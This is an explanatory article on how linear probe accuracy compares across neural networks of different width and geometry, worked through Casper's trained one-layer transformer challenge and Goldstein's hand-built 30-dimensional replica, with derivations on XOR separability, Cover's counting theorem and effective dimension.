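# Comparing linear probe results across neural networks of different width and geometry

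## What does a linear probe measure, and what is a hand-built replica?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what can be read from them. The network's own weights stay fixed. Because the result is a single percentage, people use probes to compare layers within a network, and sometimes to compare different networks. The comparison is awkward when one network is a trained model and the other is a hand-built replica, whose weights a person or a compiler has set to carry out the algorithm that the trained model is supposed to have learned. The two may give nearly the same answers but differ in how many internal activations they have and how those activations are arranged.

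### One input through a one-layer transformer

The transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and a very small one is enough to show its parts. In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) analyzed a single-layer transformer that receives three tokens, A, B and C. Tokens are the units of input, here whole numbers. A and B range from 0 to 112, and C is always 113. A rule assigns each of the 12,769 possible pairs of A and B a correct answer of 0 or 1. For example, the correct answer for the input 40, 65, 113 is 1.

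The network looks up each token's list of 128 numbers in an embedding table and adds a second list that depends only on the token's position. This gives three lists, one for each token. The network will produce its answer at the third position, where the list does not yet contain any information about 40 or 65, because the token there is always C.

An attention layer consists of several heads, eight in this network. Each head assigns the three positions positive weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average the three lists. It then multiplies this average by a matrix and adds the result to the list at the third position. That list now depends on both 40 and 65. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then computes 1,024 weighted sums of the list's 128 numbers, passes each through a non-linear function (typically one that replaces negative values with zero) and adds a weighted combination of the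 results back into the list. Finally, an unembedding matrix converts the list into one score for each possible token, and the network's answer is 0 or 1, whichever has the higher score. The network answers 98.6% of all pairs correctly.

The running list at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Its values at one point in the computation, for one input, are the network's activations there, also called its representation of that input. The post-attention residual stream, which programmers label resid_mid, is the list after attention and before the MLP. In this network, it is the earliest point at which the third position holds any information about A and B, so it is an obvious place for a probe.

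### Width and geometry

The embedding dimension, or width, is how many numbers are in the list, which is 128 in this example. A list of 128 numbers is a point in 128-dimensional space, so a data set of inputs becomes a cloud of points. Geometry means how those points are arranged relative to one another, including their scales, angles, distances and directions.

A square sheet of paper with sides of length 1 lies on a table, with a hundred dots on it. Two coordinates, x and y, fix each dot's position, so the set of dots has width 2. Lifting one corner of the sheet so that a dot at (x, y) rises to height x times y adds a third coordinate, and the width becomes 3. The geometry also changes, as the straight-line distance from the lifted corner to the opposite one grows from 1.41 to 1.73. But the information is the same, because the original pattern is still visible from directly above, and the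 heights can be calculated from it.

A network's geometry can also change without changing its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the outputs unchanged. Two networks may therefore compute the same function with activations that point in quite different directions.

### The linear probe

The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points of a machine. The practice is slightly older in language research. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to 2015 work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings.

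To probe for a label with two values, 0 and 1, a researcher runs the network on many inputs and records the activation h for each. The probe has one weight for each dimension of h, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. It predicts 1 when the score w·h + b is positive and 0 when it is negative. The researcher fits the probe by converting the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and adjusting w and b to minimize the average logistic loss, which is −log p for an input labeled 1 and −log(1 − p) for an input labeled 0. The network's own weights stay frozen. As Alain and Bengio note, the fitting problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Probe accuracy is the share of inputs whose label the probe predicts correctly.

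On the flat sheet, the probe divides the points with a straight line and labels everything on one side 1. In three dimensions the boundary is a flat plane, and in 128 dimensions it is the equivalent of a plane.

The four corners of the sheet, labeled in two different ways, are enough to show what such a classifier can and cannot do. The AND label is 1 only where both coordinates are 1, and the XOR ("exclusive or") label is 1 where exactly one coordinate is 1.

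| Corner (x, y) | AND | x + y − 1.5 | XOR | Corner after lifting (x, y, xy) | x + y − 2xy − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) | −0.5 |

For AND, the weights (1, 1) with b = −1.5 give the right sign at every corner. For XOR on the flat sheet, no choice of weights and bias works. The corner (0, 0) requires b < 0. The corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b > 0. But the corner (1, 1) requires w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. A straight line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly.

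A probe fitted in the usual way does worse than that. On these four points the logistic loss is smallest at w = 0 and b = 0, where the probe assigns a probability of one half to every point. So a fitted probe can be less accurate than the best possible linear classifier, even when the data has no noise or sampling error. A label is linearly decodable to the extent that the best linear classifier could recover it, regardless of how well a particular probe does.

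With the corner lifted, the weights (1, 1, −2) with b = −0.5 separate XOR without error in the three-dimensional cloud, although the third coordinate is computed from the other two and adds no information. Trained networks make similar changes. In the one-layer transformer, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the two classes are already separated after attention, but the boundary between them is bent. The MLP then rearranges the activations so that a straight boundary separates them, which the unembedding requires.

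### Present, decodable and used

Information about a label is present in the activations if some function, however complicated, could recover the label from them. XOR is present on the flat sheet, where a lookup table with four entries would find it. A layer that works only from the previous layer's output cannot add information about the input, a result called the data processing inequality. In practice, probe scores do improve with depth, so they can't be measuring information in this sense. A linear probe responds instead to how easy the information is to use. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels and fell almost steadily to 31% at the last of the network's sixteen blocks. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file as hexadecimal code. The code contains more information,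 but a person on the savannah could act in time only on the picture.

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the information. If someone adds a spare coordinate to a network's activations, writes the correct label into it, and sets every later weight that touches it to zero, a probe will score 100% but the coordinate will have no effect on the output. Milder cases occur in networks that nobody has altered this way. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so knowing the property could not help with the task. Probes could still recover it from the models' activations. Probe accuracy can even improve across the layers of an untrained network. In a small digit-recognition network with random weights, Alain and Bengio saw the probe's error drop from 8%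 to 2%.

A linear probe can also score low on something the network computes correctly, and this may be the bigger problem when comparing networks. For example, suppose a network's activations before the MLP are the four corners of the flat sheet. Two MLP neurons can compute r(x + y) − 2r(x + y − 1), where r(s) is s with negative values replaced by zero. This equals XOR at all four corners, so the network answers perfectly and uses both coordinates, yet no linear probe placed before the MLP can exceed 75% accuracy. A low score at one point may only mean that the network computes the answer later.

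To learn whether a network uses the information a probe finds, one has to interfere with the network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes amnesic probing, which removes from the activations everything a linear classifier could use to predict the label and then measures how much the network's output changes.

Researchers still use probes despite these limits. The survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, lists probes of language models for syntax, for places and dates, and for whether a statement is true. Many of these uses rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks encode high-level concepts as directions in their activations. The survey finds much stronger evidence that some concepts are encoded this way than that all are. Other researchers fit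 small classifiers to hidden activations as monitors. *Probing Network Decisions* (2025) used a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, to predict when an image or text classifier will be wrong. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations. One of them was 99.6% accurate on data like its training data but only 29.5% accurate on HarmBench, an unfamiliar collection of harmful requests, which suggests that it had learned surface features of the original prompts.

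### Networks with weights set by hand

Someone who studies a trained network closely usually ends up with a hypothesis in words, such as "this head copies B, and those neurons compare it with a threshold." The hypothesis can sound complete and still leave out a step. To test it, a researcher can build a replica by hand, setting every weight in an empty network as the hypothesis prescribes, with no training. The trained network is then called the original model. If the replica's answers are right, the hypothesis contains enough to do the task. If they are wrong, something is missing, and the errors help to locate it. For this purpose, Goldstein (2023), in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, built a replica of the one-layer transformer described above during a weekend hackathon in July 2023. While coding it, he discovered that he had overlooked a rule.

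A working hand-built replica shows that an architecture can perform a computation, but not that the trained model performs it the same way. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who organised a 2026 challenge to find the smallest transformer that can add ten-digit numbers, keeps trained and hand-coded entries in separate categories. He treats a hand-coded entry as a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find those weights. A replica can get details of the original model wrong even when the broad idea is right. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a hand-made specification of a small transformer that assigned depth counting to the first attention head, although the third head did it in the trained model.

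A person can choose the weights matrix by matrix, as Goldstein did and as the researcher Chris Olah had done in 2020 for the curve detectors of an image network. A person can also write a short program and have a compiler translate it into weights. The compiler in *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gives each variable of the program its own separate dimensions, so the program determines the network's width. Since November 2026, a language model has also been able to write weights directly. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) showed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do this for small game-playing networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the result and concluded that the model in effect designs a program and then compiles it.

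However it is built, a replica tends not to look like a trained network. In Astra's network for the game Breakout, 4% of the weights are non-zero, with a median size of 10, whereas Goworek and colleagues found that in a network trained by reinforcement learning, nearly all the weights are non-zero, with a median size of 0.08. *InterpBench* (2024) similarly reports that compiled transformers use only a small part of their activations for the task. A replica's activations will therefore usually differ from the original's in scale and arrangement. The widths need not match either, because the builder gives the replica as many dimensions as the algorithm needs.

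Goldstein's replica needed 30 dimensions, against 128 in the original, and when he fitted a linear probe to the post-attention residual stream of each, the replica scored lower. Belinkov stresses that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe and the data used to fit it as well as on the network, so the lower score may not mean that the replica works differently. The probe changes with the width, from 129 adjustable numbers for the original to 31 for the replica, and the geometry changes too. If two networks differ in both width and geometry, does a difference in their probe accuracies mean anything?

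## What did probing a trained transformer and its hand-built replica find?

The transformer that Goldstein copied came from a public challenge. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, released two small trained networks and asked others to work out how each one arrived at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network's answers from its weights and activations. Casper writes in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he thought they too often picked models and tasks that were easy to explain. So he chose the networks himself, made up the rules for the correct answers, and kept those rules secret until someone had solved the challenge.

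### The secret rule

The rule takes the tokens A and B, here called x and y, and builds up a score z, starting from 0, in four steps:

1. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
4. If y < 133 − x and z is now below −3, add 5.5.

The correct answer is 1 if z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. For x = 40 and y = 65, step 1 adds 3 because 1,600 is less than 1,612. Step 2 leaves z unchanged. In step 3, 40^1.5 rounds down to 252, which leaves a remainder of 4, so z drops from 3 to 2 and the answer is 1. For y = 64, the inequality in step 1 narrowly fails, so z is −1 and the answer is 0.

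The answers are easier to picture as a square image with a row for each x and a column for each y, where black is 0 and white is 1. Step 3 depends only on x, and the remainder varies irregularly from one row to the next, so neighbouring rows can look quite different. The other steps determine where the colour changes within a row. Applying the rule to all 12,769 pairs gives six kinds of row.

| Colours from y = 0 to y = 112 | Number of rows | Example |
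|---|---|---|
| All black | 32 | x = 112 |
| All white | 11 | x = 55 |
| Black, then white | 36 | x = 40 |
| White, then black | 14 | x = 56 |
| Black, white, black | 11 | x = 21 |
| White, black, white | 9 | x = 44 |

Casper trained the network on about half of the pairs. It learned the irregular horizontal stripes well, and he noticed that its few mistakes seemed to lie only near the curved boundaries.

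### Two thresholds joined by AND

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn posted their solution, *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*, on 25 May 2023. They found no obvious pattern in the attention layer, so they tried removing its dependence on the input. They replaced each head's attention weights, which normally vary from one pair of numbers to another, with their averages over the whole data set. The network still gave the same answer as before for 92.9% of pairs.

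With attention fixed in this way, the post-attention residual stream has a simple form. Once a head's weights are constant, nothing in it mixes x with y, so the contributions of the two numbers just add up:

h(x, y) = c + u(x) + v(y)

Here c is a constant list of 128 numbers, u(x) is a list that depends only on x, and v(y) is a list that depends only on y.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the activations of the full network. When they plotted the first two components and coloured each point by the network's answer, the boundary between the two classes looked like two straight lines meeting at a corner. They identified two directions in the residual stream, α and β, and predicted an answer of 1 whenever the activations passed one threshold along α and another along β. This rule matched 97.4% of the full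 network's answers, and 97.9% of the answers it gave with attention fixed. On this account, the embeddings do most of the computation.

They did not recover the secret rule and argued that nobody could feasibly read it off the weights, because the network had mostly memorized the image in compressed form. Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He took the result as evidence that networks often interpolate between nearby training examples instead of learning something like the program interpretability researchers hope to find. Goldstein, who had spent about two and a half weeks on the same network before the hackathon, thought it did contain a coherent algorithm.

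### Building the replica

One test Casper recommends for an interpretation is to replace the network with a simpler reverse-engineered one. Goldstein tried this at the Alignment Jam hackathon from 14 to 16 July 2023. He hypothesised that the network counts along y, and that each row x has its own cut-offs where the colour changes.

In row 40, the colour changes from black to white between y = 64 and y = 65, so he set the cut-off to the midpoint, 64.5. The difference y − 64.5 is −0.5 at y = 64 and 0.5 at y = 65, so it is negative throughout the black part of the row and positive throughout the white part. An MLP neuron that computes y − 64.5 is therefore active only in the white part and can add to the score for 1. A second neuron computes 64.5 − y, is active only in the black part, and adds to the score for 0.

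Rows with two changes are harder, and they exposed the rule he had overlooked. Row 21 is black up to y = 4, white from 5 to 52 and black again from 53. It needs four neurons, two for each cut-off. The table shows what each neuron adds to the scores at three values of y.

| Neuron computes | Adds to the score for | Weight | y = 2 | y = 30 | y = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 − y | 0 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
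| y − 4.5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 255 | 555 |
| 52.5 − y | 1 | 10 | 505 | 225 | 0 |
| y − 52.5 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 7,500 |

At y = 2 the replica correctly gives 0 the higher score, but with equal weights the first neuron would contribute 2.5 and the third 50.5, and the replica would output 1. This is because the neurons for the white middle section stay active beyond its far edge, and they contribute more the further y is from their cut-off. Goldstein fixed this by giving a neuron a weight of 1,000 if there is no further colour change between its cut-off and the edge of the image, in the direction in which the neuron is active, and a weight of 10 if there is one. He calls the first case "wall" and the second "center". His original hypothesis did not include this distinction, and the replica could not get every pair right without it.

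This scheme gives the replica 26 neurons. The rule has three inequalities that can change a row's colour, in steps 1, 2 and 4. Each inequality needs eight neurons, one for each combination of three choices: whether the neuron adds to the score for 0 or for 1, whether it is active to the left or to the right of the cut-off, and whether it belongs to the wall or the center case. Two more neurons handle the rows that are entirely black or entirely white. Each neuron needs its own number for every x. Where a cut-off does not apply to a row, Goldstein entered a value such as 0 or 200 that keeps the neuron at zero.

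The replica's residual stream has 26 dimensions for x, one for y and three for position. Two of the position dimensions also carry the answer to the unembedding. The replica has two attention heads and 26 MLP neurons, compared with eight heads and 1,024 neurons in the original. One head copies the 26 numbers for x to the third position, and the other copies y there. Each head directs nearly all of its attention to one position, whatever the two numbers are. The replica answered all 12,769 pairs correctly, while the trained network gets some wrong.

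### The three probe results

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had said the task was basically solved after attention. Goldstein used linear probes to test whether this was true of both networks. Each probe had to predict its own network's answer from the activations at the third position.

| Network | Width | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 128 | 85.2% |
| Replica, first version | 30 | 75.5% |
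| Replica, second version | 30 | 84.0% |

The score for the original surprised him because the classes had looked so distinct in the plot of the same activations. The replica's lower score made him think its embeddings did not match the original's. He suspected this was because some of his neurons computed y minus a cut-off and others a cut-off minus y. In the second version, he changed the attention weights so that they subtracted y from some of the 26 numbers for x, and he flipped the signs of some of the MLP's input weights to match. All the combinations now had the form cut-off minus y. The change rearranged the activations without adding any information about x or y, and the probe's accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

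Goldstein judged 84.0% "sufficiently close" to 85.2%, given the difference in width. This assumes that a narrower network should score somewhat lower. Still, he came away slightly less confident in his hypothesis, and unsure whether the original combines x and y the way his second version does. He also wanted to probe the inputs to the MLP neurons in all three networks, but didn't get to it during the hackathon.

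He acknowledged two weaknesses in the experiment. He held out no data, so each percentage is the probe's accuracy on the same pairs he fitted it to. And for lack of time, he compared each probe only with its own network's answers, not with the correct ones. The first version of the replica is always right, while the original is wrong on 1.4% of pairs (about 180), so the same predictions could score up to 1.4 points higher against one network's answers than against the other's. That difference is small compared with the first gap of 9.7 points, but larger than the 1.2-point gap that remained after the change.

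### Why 85.2% is not surprising

From the same activations, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn predicted 97.4% of the original's answers and Goldstein's probe predicted 85.2%. The difference is that they used two thresholds and the probe has only one. Suppose again that attention is fixed, so that the activations are c + u(x) + v(y). The score of a probe with weights w and constant b is then

w·h + b = f(x) + g(y)

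where f(x) = w·u(x) + w·c + b and g(y) = w·v(y). Whatever weights the probe has, its score is a number that depends only on x plus a number that depends only on y.

No such sum can reproduce Casper's image, because the end points of rows 52 and 56 form the XOR pattern. Row 52 goes from black to white, and row 56 goes from white to black.

| | y = 0 | y = 112 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 52 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 56 | 1 | 0 |

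As on the flat sheet of paper, the requirements contradict each other. For the two 1s, f(52) + g(112) and f(56) + g(0) must be positive. For the two 0s, f(52) + g(0) and f(56) + g(112) must be zero or negative. But both pairs add up to the same total. Raising y from 0 to 112 would have to raise the score in one row and lower it in the other, but g(y) adds the same amount in every row.

This 2 by 2 pattern is the only obstacle. London (2026), in *Edge partitions into induced-$2K_2$-free bipartite graphs*, describes the tables of 0s and 1s that do not contain it in any pair of rows and any pair of columns. These are exactly the tables with nested rows, where, of any two rows, one has 1s in all the columns where the other does. Reordering the columns can then put the 1s first in every row. Damásdi, Felsner and colleagues (2020), in *On Covering Numbers, Young Diagrams, and the Local Dimension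 of Posets*, draw such tables as staircases of squares, with each row at most as long as the one above. A sum is easy to find for a staircase. Let f be the number of 1s in the row plus one half, and let g be −1 for the first column, −2 for the second and so on. Then f + g is positive exactly where the table has a 1.

An imperfect probe could still do fairly well on Casper's image, even though the image is not a staircase. If g rises steadily with y, each row must be black up to some cut-off and white after it, but the cut-off can differ between rows. With the best cut-off for each row, such a sum gets 93.7% of the answers right. If g falls steadily, the best possible score is lower. A predictor can score in the mid-80s without using y at all. Always answering 0 is correct for 57.2% of pairs, and giving each row its more common colour is correct for 84.9%. The 84.9% could shift by at most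 1.4 points either way if measured against the trained network's own answers. So the original's 85.2% is about what a predictor could achieve from x alone.

A fitted probe is also unlikely to reach the best possible sum. The 113 values of f and the 113 values of g all come from the same 128 weights and one constant, so they cannot vary independently. Also, as with the XOR corners, the probe with the smallest logistic loss need not be the most accurate.

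A second threshold removes most of the difficulty. Suppose one sum rises with y, another falls with y, and the answer is 1 only where both are positive. For row 52, the first sum can change sign between y = 65 and y = 66 while the second stays positive. For row 56, the first can stay positive while the second changes sign between y = 67 and y = 68. Each row can now have one white stretch anywhere, so only the nine white-black-white rows still can't be produced. The best pair of sums gets 99.7% of the answers right. London mentions a measure for this, the Ferrers dimension, which is the smallest number of nested tables whose overlap gives a particular table. With attention fixed, the thresholds along α and β are two such tables. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that β roughly rises with y, though the network's learned filters are much less regular than the ones in this example.

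One straight boundary generally cannot reproduce an AND of two thresholds when activations are spread out, although a line was enough for the four corners of the sheet. Suppose both thresholds are 0, and take two points whose values along α and β are (−1, 5) and (5, −1). Each point fails one threshold, so the AND is 0 for both. Their midpoint, (2, 2), passes both thresholds, so its AND is 1. But a linear score at the midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so if it is negative at both ends, it must be negative at the midpoint too.

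### How far the argument applies

For the original model, the sum f(x) + g(y) is exact only when attention is fixed. In the full network, a head's attention weight on x can depend on y, so the contributions multiply as well as add, and a linear read-out could in principle fit the XOR pattern. Goldstein later found that this variation matters mostly in one head. When he let that head vary and fixed the other seven, agreement with the full network rose from 92.9% to 97.1%. Because he fitted the probe that scored 85.2% to the full network, the argument sets no strict limit on its score. Still, the network can answer nearly every pair correctly and keep its classes visibly apart after attention, while a linear probe at that point does poorly.

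The argument is closer to exact for the replica, because its attention hardly depends on the input. The replica also restricts a linear probe more. In the first version, the only dimension that carries an appreciable amount of y holds y itself, so g(y) is close to a multiple of y. A linear probe can then change each row's colour only once, and in the same direction for every row that changes. The image has 36 rows that go from black to white, 14 that go from white to black and 20 that change twice, so any linear probe of the first version will get many pairs wrong, although the MLP that follows gets every pair right. The limit of 93.7% for a steadily rising g applies here too, and the probe may not be able to reach it, because f(x) has to be a weighted sum of the 26 numbers that the replica stores for x.

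Goldstein had already suspected that the original network counts imperfectly along y, which might explain why its mistakes lie near the curved boundaries. During the hackathon he added random noise to the replica's values for y, and mistakes appeared near its boundaries too, though he described their resemblance to the original's mistakes as mixed. He later fitted separate linear probes to the original's post-attention residual stream to identify the exact values of x and y, each out of 113 possibilities. The probes were right 100% of the time for x and 78% of the time for y.

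These results fit his suspicion, but they also show that a lot of information about y is available at the point where the probe scored no better than a predictor could without y. A read-out for x can succeed where a probe for the network's answer fails, because the read-out computes 113 scores and picks the highest, while the probe compares one score with one threshold. Suppose a network stored x as one number on a line. The scores 2ix − i², one for each candidate i, are all linear in x, and the highest is always the one with i = x, so the read-out would be right every time. But a single threshold on that line could only separate small values of x from large ones, so it could not pick out the 11 white rows scattered between x = 10 and x = 101.

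## Does a larger embedding dimension raise probe accuracy by itself?

When Goldstein called 84.0% close enough to 85.2%, he was allowing for the difference in width. A wider network gives a linear probe one more adjustable weight for each extra dimension. The probe can set that weight to zero if the dimension is useless, so adding a dimension never lowers the best achievable accuracy on the fitting data. How much that accuracy rises depends on the number of inputs per dimension and on whether the new dimension holds anything that a weighted sum of the old ones could not supply.

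### Fitting pure noise

A probe with enough weights can classify every input correctly even when the labels are assigned by coin toss and so are unrelated to the activations. Thomas Cover worked out how often this happens in 1965, and *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof.

Let C(n, d) be the number of ways to label n points that a linear classifier with d free parameters can reproduce. For a probe, d is the width plus one, for the constant b. Now add one more point. Each labelling of the old points extends to at least one labelling of the new set. It extends to two if a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one free parameter, so this is possible for C(n, d − 1) of the labellings. Therefore

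C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1).

A single point can take either label, so C(1, d) = 2. Counting up from one point to n points and dividing by the 2ⁿ possible labellings gives the share of labellings that a linear classifier can reproduce. This share equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads, which is exactly one half when n = 2d.

We can check this with the four corners of the sheet of paper, where n = 4 and d = 3. The probability of at most two heads in three tosses is 7/8, so 14 of the 16 labellings are separable. The two exceptions are XOR and its reverse. Lifting one corner raises d to 4 and makes all 16 separable.

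Cover's count requires the points to be in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them, each with a 1 appended for the constant, are linearly independent. In the plane, this rules out three points on one line. Cover and Efron point out that the result restates a theorem that Steiner proved in two and three dimensions in 1826.

With 200 inputs and random labels, a probe on 128 dimensions can separate the classes perfectly with probability 99.998%. The probability is less than one in 10²⁴ on 30 dimensions. Anyone who probed Goldstein's two networks on 200 inputs and held out no data could therefore see a large accuracy gap caused by width alone.

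But he used 12,769 inputs, too many for either probe to have a realistic chance of fitting random labels perfectly. The accuracy a probe would reach on them is more useful.

### Accuracy on random labels

This is easiest to work out for a probe fitted by least squares, which minimizes the squared difference between its scores and the labels. The labels t are +1 or −1, and γ is the width divided by n. The calculation omits the constant b because it makes little difference here.

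Least squares projects the list of n labels onto the space of scores that the probe can produce. The score of input i is therefore Pᵢ₁t₁ + Pᵢ₂t₂ + … + Pᵢₙtₙ, where P is a projection matrix. Two properties of such matrices are enough:

- The diagonal entries add up to the width, so on average Pᵢᵢ = γ. This is how strongly an input's own label pulls its score in the right direction.
- The squares of the entries in row i add up to Pᵢᵢ. The other labels therefore contribute random noise with variance γ − γ² = γ(1 − γ).

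If every diagonal entry is close to the average and the noise is roughly normal, the prediction is correct whenever γ plus that noise is positive in the direction of the true label. The expected accuracy is

Φ(γ / √(γ(1 − γ))) = Φ(√(γ / (1 − γ))),

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s.

| Inputs | Width | γ | Accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 128 | 0.64 | 91% |
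| 200 | 30 | 0.15 | 66% |
| 12,769 | 128 | 0.0100 | 54.0% |
| 12,769 | 30 | 0.0023 | 51.9% |

These figures are calculated, not measured. At 200 inputs, a least-squares probe reaches only 91% accuracy on 128 dimensions, although a perfect linear classifier almost certainly exists, so the fitted probe again falls short of the best one. At 12,769 inputs, a logistic fit would give nearly the same figures as least squares, and the extra 98 dimensions add about two percentage points of accuracy.

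Extra dimensions should raise probe accuracy less on a real label than on random labels. When the labels are random, all the scores lie near zero, so a little fitted noise can flip many predictions. When the label is partly predictable, most scores are further from zero and the same noise flips few. Noise fitted pair by pair could perhaps explain the 1.2-point gap between the original and the second version of the replica, but it could not explain the 9.7-point gap between the original and the first version.

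### Irregular rows

That calculation assumes the 12,769 labels are independent, but Casper's are not. Step 3 of his rule gives each x an irregular value that all 113 pairs in its row share. Training a probe to learn which rows are mostly white is therefore more like fitting 113 arbitrary labels than 12,769.

Width matters much more at that sample size. With fixed attention, the original model has a list u(x) of 128 numbers for each of the 113 values of x. If these lists are linearly independent, the probe can give the rows any combination of scores, so it would fit 113 random row colours perfectly. By the formula above, a probe on a network that stored 26 random numbers for each x would get about 71% of the colours right. A difference in width could therefore in principle produce a gap of well over 9.7 points on this task, even with 12,769 inputs.

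Unlike random numbers, the replica's 26 numbers are closely related to the answers, because Goldstein computed them from the places where each row changes colour. The second version of the replica has the same 30 dimensions as the first, but its probe scored 84.0%, within 1.2 points of the original. The number of dimensions therefore can't be what held the first version at 75.5%.

### When more dimensions add nothing

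Extra width can also help a probe of the original only up to a point. With fixed attention, the probe's score is f(x) + g(y), which 113 values of f and 113 values of g describe completely. Adding a constant to every f and subtracting it from every g leaves the sum unchanged, so the possible scores span 225 dimensions, including the constant. A probe on 224 suitably varied dimensions can already produce all of these scores, so widening the network further would not improve the best linear probe.

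Extra width can't make the XOR pattern separable. The contributions of x and y add, so the four inputs that formed the pattern are the corners of a parallelogram, which lies in a plane however many dimensions the embedding has. This is consistent with Cover's theorem, which implies that a probe with 12,769 free parameters can fit any labelling of 12,769 points if the points are in general position. The points here are not, because these four lie in the same plane.

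The original has 128 dimensions, which is below the limit of 225, so extra width could still help a probe there. The replica is further below it, with 30 dimensions, of which at most 27 vary across inputs at the third token. The other three are reserved for position, and attention copies nothing into them, so they are the same for every input.

For other labels, a single dimension is enough. A probe that picks the highest of 113 scores can recover an exact value from one coordinate, as in the earlier example with x. The replica stores y in one coordinate, so the best such probe would identify y every time, whereas Goldstein's probe of the 128-dimensional original reached 78% accuracy.

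Accuracy here depends on the precision of the stored value, because an error of more than half a unit leads to a wrong answer. A single coordinate that held y with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.4 would also score about 78%.

For x, the comparison would go the other way. Goldstein's probe of the original identified x every time. In the replica, the 32 all-black rows have no colour changes, so the replica's construction gives them practically the same 26 numbers, and the 11 all-white rows also share one set. In practice, a probe could identify at most 72 of the 113 rows correctly, or 64%. The narrower network is therefore more accurate on one label and less accurate on the other, and both differences come from what its builder or its training put into the dimensions.

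### Effective dimension

If the nominal width says so little, a count of the dimensions that a network really uses might be a better guide. Researchers call this the effective dimension. A common measure is the participation ratio, which Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, compute from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the activations along their principal components:

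(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is k. In one simulation, a trained network with 1,024 dimensions had 56.57% of its variance along one direction and 43.00% along another, so its participation ratio was about 2. The reported ratios for two large pretrained image models with hundreds of dimensions were also low, between 8.7 and 16.6 on three sets of simple rendered images. Randomly initialized copies of the same models had ratios of at most 3.8.

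The information needed to predict a label can also occupy a small part of the space. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a 512-dimensional transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello. Ordinary linear probes predicted the state of each of the 64 squares from its activations with 99% accuracy. A more restricted probe, which first reduced the 512 numbers to a 52-by-2 table, was also 99% accurate, which suggests that 104 dimensions were enough for the whole board.

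The participation ratio is a poor guide to what a probe can do, however, because it weights directions by their variance. For the four corners of the flat sheet, the ratio is 2. Lifting a corner adds a direction that makes XOR separable, but the ratio rises only to 2.1 because that direction accounts for about 6% of the variance. A probe with no penalty on its weights can multiply a low-variance direction by a large number and use it as well as any other. A low participation ratio therefore doesn't imply a low probe score, and matching two networks on the ratio would not guarantee a fair comparison.

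### Probing untrained networks

Width can also raise probe accuracy for a reason unrelated to overfitting. In the lifted sheet example, a simple, untrained non-linear step added a useful coordinate, x times y. A network with random weights produces many such coordinates, and the wider it is, the more likely some weighted sum of them comes close to the label.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They took pairs of numbers, turned each pair into 256 random cosine waves and passed these through a two-layer network with random weights. They then trained a linear probe to recover the original pair from the network's output. R², the share of the variance that the probe explains, rose smoothly with the width of the random network and was close to 1 at a width of about 100. From that width on, the probe's R² could not be used to tell the random network from one trained to report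 the pair.

The same experiment came out differently on a realistic model, a 768-dimensional version of the pretrained image model DINOv3. The inputs were drawings of people and animals, and the probes predicted the positions of the figures.

| Network | Probe penalty | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | fixed | 0.88 |
| Random weights | fixed | 0.33 |
| Random weights | tuned by cross-validation | 0.66 |

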